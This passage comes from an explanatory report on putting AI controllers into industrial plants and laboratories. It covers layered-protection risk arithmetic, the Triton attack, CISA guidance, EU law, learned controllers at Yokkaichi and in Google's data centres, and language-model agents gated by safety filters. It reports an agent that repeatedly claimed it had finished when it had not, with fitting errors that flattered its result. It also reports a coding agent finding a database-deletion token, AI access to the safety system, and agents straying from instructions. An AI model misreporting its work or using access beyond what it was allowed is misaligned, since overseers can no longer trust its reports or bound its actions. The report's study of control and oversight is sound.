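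Marszal concedes that assuming a failure every ten years is pessimistic for most control loops (a loop is one sensor, its controller and its valve). *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) makes the same point with a site that has 200 loops. At that rate, one of them would fail dangerously every two or three weeks, which doesn't match most plants' experience. But as Kenexis explains, a company that claims a lower failure rate is claiming a SIL 1 controller, and has to design, document and test it as one. The same applies to AI, so a good record in trials would not entitle a company to assume that its controller fails once a century.

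### One accident in a million years

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the rate of the initial fault by the chance that each layer fails. For the vessel, suppose that:

- the control system fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year
- the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm 1 time in 10, which HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives as typical for a well-designed system
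- the SIS fails 1 time in 100, the best performance that still counts as SIL 1
- the relief valve fails 1 time in 100, the planning value in AIChE's *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*.

The result is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year

or one in a million years. No single part of this plant is especially reliable. The low figure comes from multiplying, and multiplying is valid only if a failure in one layer does not make a failure in the next more likely.

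In Beedle's main example, a vessel overfills because its level control loop has failed, and the high-level alarm takes its reading from the same loop. The alarm may stay silent just when the operator needs it, so Beedle gives it no credit as a protection layer. In the calculation above, removing that credit would raise the accident rate tenfold, to one in 100,000 years.

These figures are conventions for comparing designs, and nobody has observed a plant long enough to measure them. Beedle thinks the figures often exaggerate risk and lead companies to pay for protection they don't need. Onshus and colleagues say analysts also make errors that understate risk, because they often take failure rates from tables and assume that layers are independent without checking either.

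### An AI controller that fails every month

Now suppose the company replaces the ordinary controller with an AI controller that makes a dangerous mistake once a month. If nothing else changes, the same calculation gives

12 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00012 accidents a year

or one in about 8,300 years. The AI fails 120 times as often, so there are 120 times as many accidents, although three other layers still prevent nearly all of them.

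The alarm and operator stop nine failures in ten, leaving 1.2 a year for the SIS to handle. HSE puts the boundary between "low demand" and "high demand" at once a year, and the two require different calculations, so simple multiplication starts to become unreliable at this point.

The reason lies in what the figure of 0.01 means. An SIS can develop a hidden fault, such as a stuck shutdown valve, that nobody discovers until the next test. Let λ be the number of hidden faults a year and T the number of years between tests. A fault stays hidden for T/2 on average, so the share of time during which the system would not work is

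λ × T / 2

With a test every year, a value of 0.01 means that λ is 0.02, or one hidden fault in 50 years.

If demands are rare, the chance that one arrives while a fault is hidden is about 0.01, and analysts can multiply the demand rate by that figure. But if the alarm shares the AI's faulty sensor, all 12 failures a year reach the SIS, and a hidden fault lasts only until the next monthly failure. The SIS does not respond, the relief valve opens, and staff find and repair the fault. Each hidden fault therefore lets through only one event, which gives about 0.02 events a year. Multiplying would give 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, six times too many. For high-demand functions, analysts instead use the safety function's own dangerous failure rate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* explains.

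In this respect, multiplication makes the AI look worse than it is, but other errors could make it look better than it is. An AI that fails every month may fail in the same way each time. If the alarm misses that kind of failure, it will miss all of them rather than one in ten. Operators who deal with the same alarm every month may also get better at responding or stop taking it seriously. HSE (2016) warns in slides that LOPA is poorly suited to complex systems because it assumes that failures are independent. The result for an AI controller is best treated as a rough guide.

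### If the AI can also change the safety system

A much bigger loss occurs if the AI can alter the SIS, for example by raising the pressure at which it acts. Let q be the share of the AI's dangerous failures that also disable the SIS. The chance that the SIS does not work when the AI fails is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.01

If q is 1 in 10, this is 0.109 instead of 0.01, so the SIS is about 11 times less effective. The table uses simple multiplication for each case.

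| Controller | Accidents a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fails once in ten years | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 years |
| AI, fails monthly | 0.00012 | 8,300 years |
| AI, fails monthly; 1 failure in 10 also disables the SIS | 0.0013 | 760 years |
| AI, fails monthly; every failure also disables the SIS | 0.012 | 83 years |

In the worst case, greater reliability would not make up for giving the AI access to the SIS. An AI that failed a tenth as often, but disabled the SIS each time, would cause ten times as many accidents as one that failed every month but had no access to the SIS. If the AI that failed every month could both disable the SIS and silence the alarm, only the relief valve would be left, and it would have to open every month.

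Knowing which systems an AI controller can write to is more useful than knowing how often it is wrong. An agent that writes code for the control system may work on the same engineering computer that staff use to program the safety instrumented system (SIS), which could give it access to the SIS without anyone intending it. At PocketOS, a coding agent found a token that could delete the live database, which nobody there had intended.

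### Triton, an attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers entered the company's office network, moved into the plant's OT network and then reached its Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. They installed malware, later named Triton, that changed the controllers' own program in memory. It could have made the safety system stop working or act dangerously while the plant appeared to run normally.

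The attack failed because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down safely. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that this happened twice. An excerpt in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware* describes the second shutdown, on the evening of 4 August, when control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. Investigators found the malware only because of the shutdown.

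The controllers' fault detection worked, but the attackers' code was clumsy. With better code, the attackers might have left the plant running without protection until the next real emergency.

The Triconex controllers were separate machines built for safety, but staff or an intruder could reprogram them over a network. They enforced an independent software limit, as the water plant's networked controller did. Malware could change that kind of limit, but not one set by the spring in a relief valve.

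Triton also shows that the failure-rate calculation leaves out deliberate attacks. A rate of 1 in 100 describes parts that fail by chance, but an attacker who controls the SIS can make it fail every time. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required companies to assess security risks to the SIS. In 2026, researchers tested how well AI agents can attack simulated industrial systems. Such agents may let future attackers succeed with less expertise.

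Most of the FBI's advice is meant to restore physical separation. The FBI recommends that plants put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets and never connect the computers that program the controllers to any other network. It also recommends that operators' screens show an alarm whenever someone turns a safety controller's key switch to "PROGRAM". The switch is a hardware limit only while the key is in the right position, so the FBI wants regular checks of the keys.

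The FBI also recommends a one-way gateway, or data diode, for any program that needs data from the safety system. In one design that Onshus and colleagues describe, a light-emitting diode on one side sends signals to a light sensor on the other. The receiving side has no light source, so it cannot send anything back. An AI on the receiving side can therefore read every pressure in the plant but physically cannot change any of them through that connection.

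Diodes are inconvenient because someone eventually has to update the equipment behind them, and sending a technician is slow and expensive, especially to an offshore platform. Onshus and colleagues report that many users add a second connection for updates, which removes the diode's guarantee. They also found that control and safety systems on Norwegian platforms commonly share operator stations and communication channels, and that companies generally lacked systematic analyses of these dependencies.

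### The guidance of December 2025

CISA's guidance sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the physical equipment. Predictive models trained on sensor data typically work near the equipment, for example to detect a failing pump. Language models typically work in the company's business systems, possibly on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can make up plausible but false information.

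This wording is unusually firm for such a document, although it appears in a single cell of a long table of risks. It would clearly rule out using a language model to decide whether to shut down a reactor, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that summarises alarms for an operator who then decides. According to the same table, false information can lead operators into unsafe conditions, so leaving the decision to a human does not remove the risk.

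The guidance combines several safeguards, and they suit different uses.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This is their strongest recommendation, particularly if a data diode enforces the one-way flow. It works for an AI that only gives advice. For example, the guidance describes a fictional company that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The AI reads data and people schedule the repairs, so the main risk from a wrong prediction is replacing a part too early.

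Even for this use, the agencies want operators to compare false alarms with the number of real failures. If 2 of 100 generators will fail next month, a model that detects 90% of real failures but also flags 5% of healthy machines will flag an average of 1.8 failing generators and 4.9 healthy ones. Only about a quarter of its warnings will be right, so staff may start to ignore them.

**Human intervention points.** An AI that controls equipment needs a way to send commands in, so a one-way connection that only lets data out can no longer protect the plant. The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. If an AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human involvement. For example, an AI might be free to set a target temperature between 180 °C and 190 °C but need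 an operator's approval to go outside that range, or whenever a separate thermometer disagreed with its own.

A person is a fairly weak layer of protection, though. HSE puts the human failure rate at one in ten, or one in 100 at best with exceptional care. The people approving requests from Claude Code did far worse. CISA and its partners also warn that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

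Companies should set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI and returns to conventional automation or manual operation. This is sensible because most plants already have a conventional controller that engineers understand well. However, the AI's failure must be detected in time, and a check that reads the same faulty sensor as the AI may miss it. The company also has to maintain the old controller and keep its operators in practice.

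Some equipment now comes with AI built in. The agencies advise buyers to require vendors to give details of any AI features, ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and keep the ability to turn the AI features off.

The agencies write that as a company gains experience, its software safety thresholds can shift from fixed set points to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. This recommendation fits poorly with the rest of the guidance. Anomaly detection can find subtle faults that a fixed limit would miss, but it is hard to list everything it will overlook, whereas a fixed limit is as easy to test as a payment cap. It would be safer to add anomaly detection and keep the fixed limits.

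The guidance is voluntary. It acknowledges a lack of AI standards for OT, since existing international standards mostly cover ordinary computer systems, and warns that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. The NSA (2025) summary reasonably advises companies to use AI in OT only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, but each company judges the benefits for itself.

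### What the law requires

Norway's petroleum regulations are binding and already limit what AI can do, although they don't mention it. On offshore platforms, the process safety system must be able to work independently of other systems, and it may be connected to them only if their faults cannot harm it. Equipment must have two independent levels of protection, so that a single fault cannot disable both. If a fault would stop the safety system from working, the system must go to a safe state or stay in one. A company could therefore let an AI adjust the flow of oil, but not if a mistake by the AI could disable the shutdown system.

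In an analysis for the Norwegian regulator, Onshus and colleagues proposed that protection against unwanted data should also count as a barrier. The rules mainly treat a barrier as something that controls energy, such as pressure or fire. The broader definition would apply to both malware and AI.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the AI itself, and classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, build in logging and human oversight, show that the system is accurate and robust, and monitor it in use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

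The list covers utilities but does not mention refineries or chemical plants, so it may not cover a plant like the one Triton hit. AI that forms part of certain regulated products can be high-risk by a separate route, with duties that start on 2 August 2028. It may also be hard to decide whether an AI that only saves energy is a "safety component". The calculation for the vessel suggests that such an AI can matter a great deal to safety, because every mistake it makes puts another demand on the protective layers.

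Technical standards will probably decide what the Act means in practice, because a company can show that it complies by following an officially recognised standard. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024, but it sets no requirements. In October 2024, Myklebust and colleagues described a planned successor, TS 22440, that would set requirements, and they expected certification bodies to ask for such documents even before they became full standards.

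TR 5469 describes a way to use AI in a safety function without relying on it completely. The AI's output passes through limiting logic that keeps it within a safe range. A supervisor, either a person or another program, monitors the output and can switch to a simple backup that does little more than bring the plant to a safe state. The design works best if the limiting logic and the backup are independent software limits, and it is much weaker if the supervisor is a second AI trained on the same data.

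Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be part of a safety function only in rare cases. They see more use for it as an assistant that compares past risk analyses or classifies equipment failures. Companies already use learned controllers for ordinary control, including at a chemical plant and in data-centre cooling, where conventional protection can remain in place.

If AI is used in a safety function, existing standards don't cover several stages of its development and use, such as preparing the training data, training the model, and checking whether plant conditions have drifted away from that data. Updates are especially awkward because IEC 61511 requires companies to review and approve every change to a safety system except replacing a part with an identical one. A retrained model is not an identical part, even if it has the same name and runs on the same computer, so each new version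 would need its own review.

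## Machine-learning control of a chemical plant and of data-centre cooling

A learned controller is a program that learns to run equipment from data or simulated practice, instead of following rules an engineer wrote. By 2018 Google was using one to control cooling at several data centres, and in 2022 a chemical plant in Japan used another to operate part of a distillation column. Both made adjustments without a person approving each one. They work with measurements such as temperatures and liquid levels, and neither is a language model. The companies have reported large energy savings and no accidents, but there is little independent evidence.

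### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR during the trial and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Fluctuations in the column's liquid level can reduce the product's quality. The column runs on waste heat and steam, and the operators want to use as little steam as possible.

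Plants usually hold a level steady with PID control. If e is the gap between the target and the measured level, the controller calculates

valve setting = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

where engineers tune the three constants. The terms respond to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. This works well for one valve and one target. At Yokkaichi, changes in the weather kept disturbing the column, and the plant wanted to save steam as well as hold the level. More advanced conventional control had not worked either, so operators set two valves by hand.

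Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, automated the job with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Yokogawa (2022) and an undated customer story, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, describe the steps:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, and the program practised on it.
2. They checked the resulting controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data.
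3. Operators typed the controller's valve settings into the control system by hand, much as Utah's physicians at first approved every prescription.
4. The controller set the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

The whole project took 18 months and received a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Yokogawa reported that the product met its specifications throughout and that operators had to do little more than monitor the column. The operators were nervous at first because the controller moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. During the trial, several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it. It is good that they were watching closely, but operators should be able to stop a controller they doubt without asking first.

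The controller resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that control stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that holding the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. The comparison is with an earlier period, so some of the difference could have other causes.

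In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and cited this as a sign of robustness. Its customer story, however, describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but if they are the same one, the evidence for robustness is weaker than it looks.

### From one column to a standard product

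In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid-gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Early results showed a 10–15% reduction in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity use. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

Yokogawa (2026) says AI functions have been a standard part of CENTUM, its main control system, since 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that the AI runs inside the same field controller as the conventional loops. If so, a fault in that controller could disable both the AI and the conventional control meant to take over from it, which makes a separate safety system more important. The same summary reports that the EU's July amendment to its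 AI Act excludes software that only optimises a process from the "safety component" category, unless its failure would endanger people. Whether an AI that moves valves counts as a safety component could therefore depend on the plant.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. The staff learned from the recommendations but found them a lot of work to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which changed the settings itself.

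Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The system then sent the data centre the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety limits. The networks' training data grew from about 12 million examples in September 2017 to more than 80 million in July 2018.

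Google measured the result in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed). The improvement over past performance rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. At 30%, a plant that had used 0.60 kilowatts per ton would use 0.42. The saving applies only to cooling, so if cooling took a tenth of a site's electricity, the site's total use would fall by 3%. As at Yokkaichi, the baseline was an earlier period, and the company that built the system reported the result.

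The data-centre cooling system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as an example without a public primary source that confirms the method, but a later paper by DeepMind and Google calls its own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one used in the data centres. For safety, the label matters much less than the fact that the system acted on a neural network's predictions.

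### The limits around each controller

| Limit | Where | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Reject actions the model is unsure about | Google | Model guardrail |
| Check each action against the operators' list of limits | Google | Software, before the action leaves the cloud |
| Check it again in the local control system | Google | Independent software limit |
| Switch to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit | Google | Software |
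| Let operators stop the AI at any time | Both | Human decision, through software |
| Keep the existing interlocks | Yokkaichi | At least partly software |
| Keep the emergency shutoff and fire protection | Yokkaichi | Separate physical equipment |

The double check is the most useful of Google's measures. If the operators allowed cooling water between 6 °C and 12 °C, and a software error in the cloud let through a command for 4 °C, the local system would still reject it. The second check would not help if the operators had entered the wrong range in both places.

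None of the eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list is a physical device. Google also restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen it later. This was a cautious start, but good performance within a narrow range is only weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a wider one.

Google's system could fall back on the rules that had previously run the cooling. At Yokkaichi, a staff member said they can "simply stop the AI" and return to normal operation, but for these two valves that meant setting them by hand, because no conventional controller had managed it. After several years of AI control, the operators may be out of practice, a risk that the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology also raises. Regular manual shifts would maintain their skills but use some extra steam.

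### A better test in two other buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) followed up Google's work with a much stronger study design. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, they tested a similar controller on a university's cooling plant and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. DeepMind and Google ran the tests with Trane, which supplied the conventional controllers.

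For three months at each site, the AI and the conventional controller ran on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the buildings were different, and Trane had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand. The companies were reporting on their own product, but alternating the controllers daily rules out many other explanations for the savings.

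The study is also unusually frank about limits. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its own commands and 24 on what happened afterwards, such as the temperature of the water. Ordinary code can enforce a limit on a command every time. A limit on an outcome depends on a prediction, so the controller kept only actions for which

predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious it is. For example, suppose the water must stay at or below 12 °C and the model predicts 11.5 °C with an uncertainty of 0.4 °C. With α = 1 the total is 11.9, and the action passes. With α = 2 it is 12.3, and the controller rejects it. If the prediction is badly wrong, neither setting helps. In practice, the AI sometimes broke these outcome limits, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's. Some of the limits had been set too tightly for either to meet.

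The training data also caused problems. The conventional controller had nearly always responded in the same way, so its records contained little information about what other settings would do. Models trained on them often predicted energy use from the current conditions alone, regardless of the proposed settings. Ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed this. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time, such as the water temperature, and checking whether the prediction changed as expected. Temperature sensors also drifted, and their readings jumped when somebody recalibrated them.

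The researchers retrained the model every day, so the controller changed during each trial. Daily retraining was acceptable because fixed limits applied to every version's commands, and the building's own control system made further safety checks. According to the 2026 survey, the agent handed control back when it had no safe action available, and the evidence comes from two live experiments, not a lasting rollout.

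### An agent that restarts equipment under attack

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to decide when to respond to a cyberattack by restarting a process, a much blunter action than adjusting a valve. They built a software replica of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network, breaks into a supervisory computer, learns how it controls the tanks and then tampers with them.

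The agent cannot see the attacker. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of network packets and chooses one of seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its password and network address. This removes the attacker's access but can interrupt production.

Le and Stadler trained the agent to minimise a total cost. A tampered tank costs 10 points for each 30-second period, and resetting one tank process costs 3. If p is the probability that someone has tampered with the tank, then looking just one period ahead, a reset is worthwhile when

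10p > 3, or p > 0.3

If the penalty for a reset were 8 points, the threshold would be 0.8. The agent's caution depends heavily on numbers that people choose. A penalty of 3 may suit a water tank but would be far too low for a reactor that is dangerous to restart.

The researchers recorded traffic for 40,000 periods, or about 14 days. Measuring how traffic varied with every combination of network state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or roughly 95 years, so they measured only how it varied with the attacker's current action.

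The best agent kept 500 guesses about how far the attacker had got and updated them every period. The researchers tested it in 20 runs against each of three kinds of attacker: one that attacked the tanks directly, one that explored first and one that avoided recently reset machines. Its costs were close to those of an agent that could see everything, but higher than in the simulator where it had trained.

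Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real attacker may not follow. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or kinds of attack, and left operational safety for future work. Twenty runs are also too few to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If the agent made a serious error in 1 run in 100, there would be an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing none in 20 runs.

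The study is good evidence that packet counts can help track an intruder, but not that the agent could safely restart a real process. Pogorelec suggests showing staff the probability that an attacker has taken over each machine, which would not require letting the agent act. A plant that did let it act would need an interlock to block restarts in unsafe conditions and a daily cap on how many the agent could order. Otherwise, an attacker who learned which traffic triggers a reset could use the agent to keep the plant offline.

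### How much a good record proves

By the rule of three, a 35-day trial with no dangerous failures is compatible with a rate as high as one every 12 days, and a year with none is compatible with up to three a year. A plant would need to run for about 30 years without a failure to show that a learned controller fails no more than once in ten years, the rate most companies assume for an ordinary control system.

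Thirty plants could gather the same evidence in one year, and Yokogawa's decision to make AI control a standard function could eventually make this possible. But each plant would have its own model and hazards, so the results would be only partly comparable. The plants would also have to report their failures. Companies tend to publicise their successes, and a plant that switched off its AI after a month would probably not announce it. In Yokogawa's customer story, a member of the plant's staff puts the controller's reliability at "100%", but a count of alarms, manual interventions and times the operators stopped the AI would be much more useful.

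The savings are easier to believe than the safety record, because operators can measure steam or electricity use every day. These were also good tasks to start with, because sensors measure the level or temperature continuously and a poor setting often wastes energy or spoils product before it endangers anyone, which gives operators time to step in. There may be no such warning when an agent sends a payment to a fraudster.

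These advantages may not carry over to other processes in the same plant. The Yokkaichi staff would like to use the AI in polymerisation, the step that turns butadiene into rubber, but expect it to be difficult. Polymerisation gives off heat, and in some reactors the heat can speed up the reaction until it runs out of control. Years of good results on the distillation column would not show that the AI could prevent this, or that operators would have time to take over.

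## Language-model agents running laboratory hardware

Laboratories have begun to let language models write and run the code that controls their instruments. The controllers at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres could only adjust a few settings, whereas a program can do almost anything the control software allows. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that ran a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University. Such experiments hold single charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields and control them with lasers. Faulty code can damage the apparatus, so a separate program, the safety filter, checks what each script would do before it runs.

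### One script, from proposal to execution

Suppose the operator asks the agent to find the exact laser frequency that excites a calcium ion. The agent writes a script that steps the laser through a range of frequencies and records how often the ion responds. The script then goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits the script to the filter. Its connection leads nowhere else.
2. The filter reads the code without running it and rejects forbidden commands, such as those that would start other programs on the laboratory's computers.
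3. The filter runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer, where software models stand in for the real devices. This produces a list of every operation the script would carry out, such as setting a frequency or a voltage.
4. The filter compares each operation with the limits the operator has set for that device. A single value outside its limits blocks the script.
5. If every operation passes, the filter issues an authorisation token for this exact script. The token works once and is not valid for an altered version.
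6. A second program passes the script to ARTIQ, the laboratory's control software, which runs it on the real apparatus. The agent receives the results and can revise the script and submit it again.

The simulation is necessary because a value that exceeds a limit may not appear in the code. For example, a loop that starts at an amplitude of 0.2 and adds 0.05 ten times ends at 0.7. If the limit is 0.5, the filter detects this in the simulated operations and blocks the script before the first real pulse.

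The filter doesn't use a language model to make decisions, so it gives the same result for the same script under the same limits. This makes it an independent software limit, like a bank's payment cap. In a test, it approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts. By the rule of three, it might still wrongly reject up to about 0.5% of similar scripts, which is low enough that staff would have little reason to work around it. Adversarial testing found limits to its protection, and Wang and colleagues designed it to catch honest mistakes, not to stop a determined attacker.

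Riesebos and Brown (2022) originally built the simulator, described in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software*, so that programmers could test their code without the equipment. It ran 6.9 times faster than the real hardware on average, and with suitable settings it predicted the timing with 97.9% accuracy. That is good enough for finding bugs, but the simplified device models are a weakness for safety, because the filter can check only what they reproduce.

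The filter also stores approved scripts so that it does not have to simulate them again. If the operator later tightens a limit, the old approvals stay valid until somebody cancels them by hand. Wang and colleagues chose this because repeating every simulation would slow down routine tuning, but it means the operator has to remember to cancel the old approvals.

### When a person must approve

The filter blocks a script and refers it to a person if the script uses a device with no recorded limits or if the simulation is inconclusive. Actions that always need a person's approval include switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, which loses all of them. They also include any command to an instrument the simulator does not cover, such as the waveform generator that drives a magnetic coil.

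A person's token can allow a set number of repeats, and it stays valid across sessions until someone revokes it. This spares operators the repeated approval requests that tired Claude Code's users, but nobody checks again before each repeat.

### Scripts that depend on a measurement

Some experiment scripts have to react to measurements as they run. For example, a script might count the photons coming from an ion and apply a strong laser pulse only if the ion is bright. The simulator has no real ion to measure, so it always returns a count of zero, as if the ion were dark. The strong pulse therefore never appears in the list of operations, so the filter cannot check whether it would exceed a limit.

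Simulating every possible outcome soon becomes impractical. If each measurement has two outcomes, a script with n measurements has up to 2ⁿ paths, which is 1,024 for ten measurements and more than a billion for 30. Some scripts also repeat a step until a measurement succeeds, so nobody knows in advance how many measurements there will be.

Wang and colleagues therefore allow automatic approval only for scripts whose operations do not depend on measurements, and the filter rejects those it recognises as breaking this rule. This did not affect the calibrations at Duke, because every operation was fixed before the script ran. The agent could still react to results between scripts, since each new script went through the filter again. But the restriction rules out techniques such as active reset, which measures an ion and immediately corrects its state. A power limit built into the laser's electronics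 would still work in such cases, because it would act on the actual command whatever the measurement was.

### Results at Duke and Maryland

The Duke trap held one calcium ion and one molecular ion. The agent built five calibrations from short prompts and details the operators supplied, such as the laser layout. It cooled the ions, found the laser frequency, cooled the ions further, drove the calcium ion between two states, and measured how long the ion kept a quantum state.

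The agent needed advice on only one of the five, the second round of cooling. Operators told it to take more measurements at each point, use a stricter test of whether a curve fitted the data, and shorten the sequence. It then changed its method and cut the sequence from about 80 milliseconds to 19. The ions' two main patterns of motion ended with averages of 0.20 and 0.45 quanta of energy, close to the minimum of zero.

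A harder task was to cancel the magnetic noise from 60 Hz mains electricity. The agent measured the noise and calculated an opposing waveform for a coil. Without correction, the quantum signal first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds. With the waveform, it lasted about 1.5 milliseconds. An existing technique, starting each measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, gave the same 1.5 milliseconds, which is good evidence that the waveform cancelled the noise.

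The agent needed help from its operators. It kept adjusting the size and delay of the whole waveform and repeatedly reported that it had finished. Operators had to point out that each frequency in the noise needed its own correction. They also chose a better measure of success and spotted errors in curve fitting that would have made the result look better than it was. When Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the physics questions separately, it answered them correctly. They suspect that the long record of earlier attempts kept the model on one approach, but they base this on a single project.

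The team ran the same software on the control hardware of an independent experiment at the University of Maryland, without trapped ions. The agent varied laser frequencies, switches and radio-frequency signals while the filter enforced the limits. The test showed that the software works with another laboratory's ARTIQ equipment, but not that the agent could calibrate a second experiment. A laboratory with different control software would first need a simulator of similar quality.

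*Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (2026) describes a longer deployment, in which an agent did routine maintenance on a quantum processor over 90 days and more than 850 experimental engagements. Even if none of these had caused damage, the true rate of damage could be as high as about 1 in 280 engagements.

### The gas doser and the oven

Wang and colleagues kept the agent from operating two especially hazardous pieces of equipment, the gas doser and the oven. The gas doser is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where it reacts with a calcium ion to make the molecular ion. ARTIQ can operate the doser, so the doser's commands appear in the simulation, but the filter rejects any script that uses it. The oven, which supplies atoms for the trap, has its own power supply. ARTIQ does not control that supply, and the agent has no interface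 to it.

| | Gas doser | Atom oven |
|---|---|---|
| Can ARTIQ operate it? | Yes | No |
| What stops the agent? | A "denied" entry in the filter's settings | No connection |
| What could undo the protection? | A changed setting or a fault in the filter | A new connection |
| Type of limit | Independent software limit | Hardware-level constraint |

The gate is software that protects hardware, although the paper's title calls the whole system "hardware-safety-gated". Only the oven has a hardware-level constraint. Even that has to be maintained, because the oven's power supply takes commands over a cable, and an agent that gained access to the machine at the other end could send those commands.

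Withholding the oven also causes delays, since a person has to reload the trap when it loses its ions. The delays are acceptable because the agent rarely needs the oven. Withholding the lasers would not work, because the agent needs them in every script.

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source near Chicago. They recommend treating an agent as a fallible operator, never as a safety controller. Limits on how far and how fast equipment moves should be in its firmware or control system wherever possible, and a person should confirm irreversible actions. They don't count instructions in a prompt as a safety boundary. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* found that agents tested on an atomic force microscope could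 deviate from their instructions, which it calls "sleepwalking".

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs scans at an X-ray source in Berkeley, California. The agent asks for confirmation before large motor movements, but the facility does not rely on this for safety. Device controllers limit movement, and independent hardware systems protect people from radiation. Both block unsafe commands, whether from the agent or a person.

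### A sputtering machine with the operators' interlocks

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, also relied on the limits that already applied to people. Their machine, in China, makes X-ray mirrors by sputtering, which knocks atoms off a block of material so that they coat a surface. Each mirror needed 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick.

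The agent wrote recipes in the machine's own language. Its access key let it start and stop recipes but not command devices directly. The control software checked each request against the key and applied the same interlocks to the agent as to the operators' panels. This is sensible because staff do not have to keep two sets of interlocks consistent. Unlike the Duke filter, this arrangement has not faced a deliberate attack. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper lists 16 defects found during the work, many of them in that software.

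Interlocks designed for operators may depend on someone watching the machine. In the first session, the plasma needed for sputtering never ignited. The agent missed this because its reading from the power supply was out of date, and Penkov, who was at the machine, ordered the agent to stop. When a fault paused the machine, the gas kept flowing and the valves stayed open. The software also reported commands as successful when it accepted them, before they had taken effect, so the agent had to check the device after each command, and even then the reading could be wrong.

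### Harm within the permitted bounds

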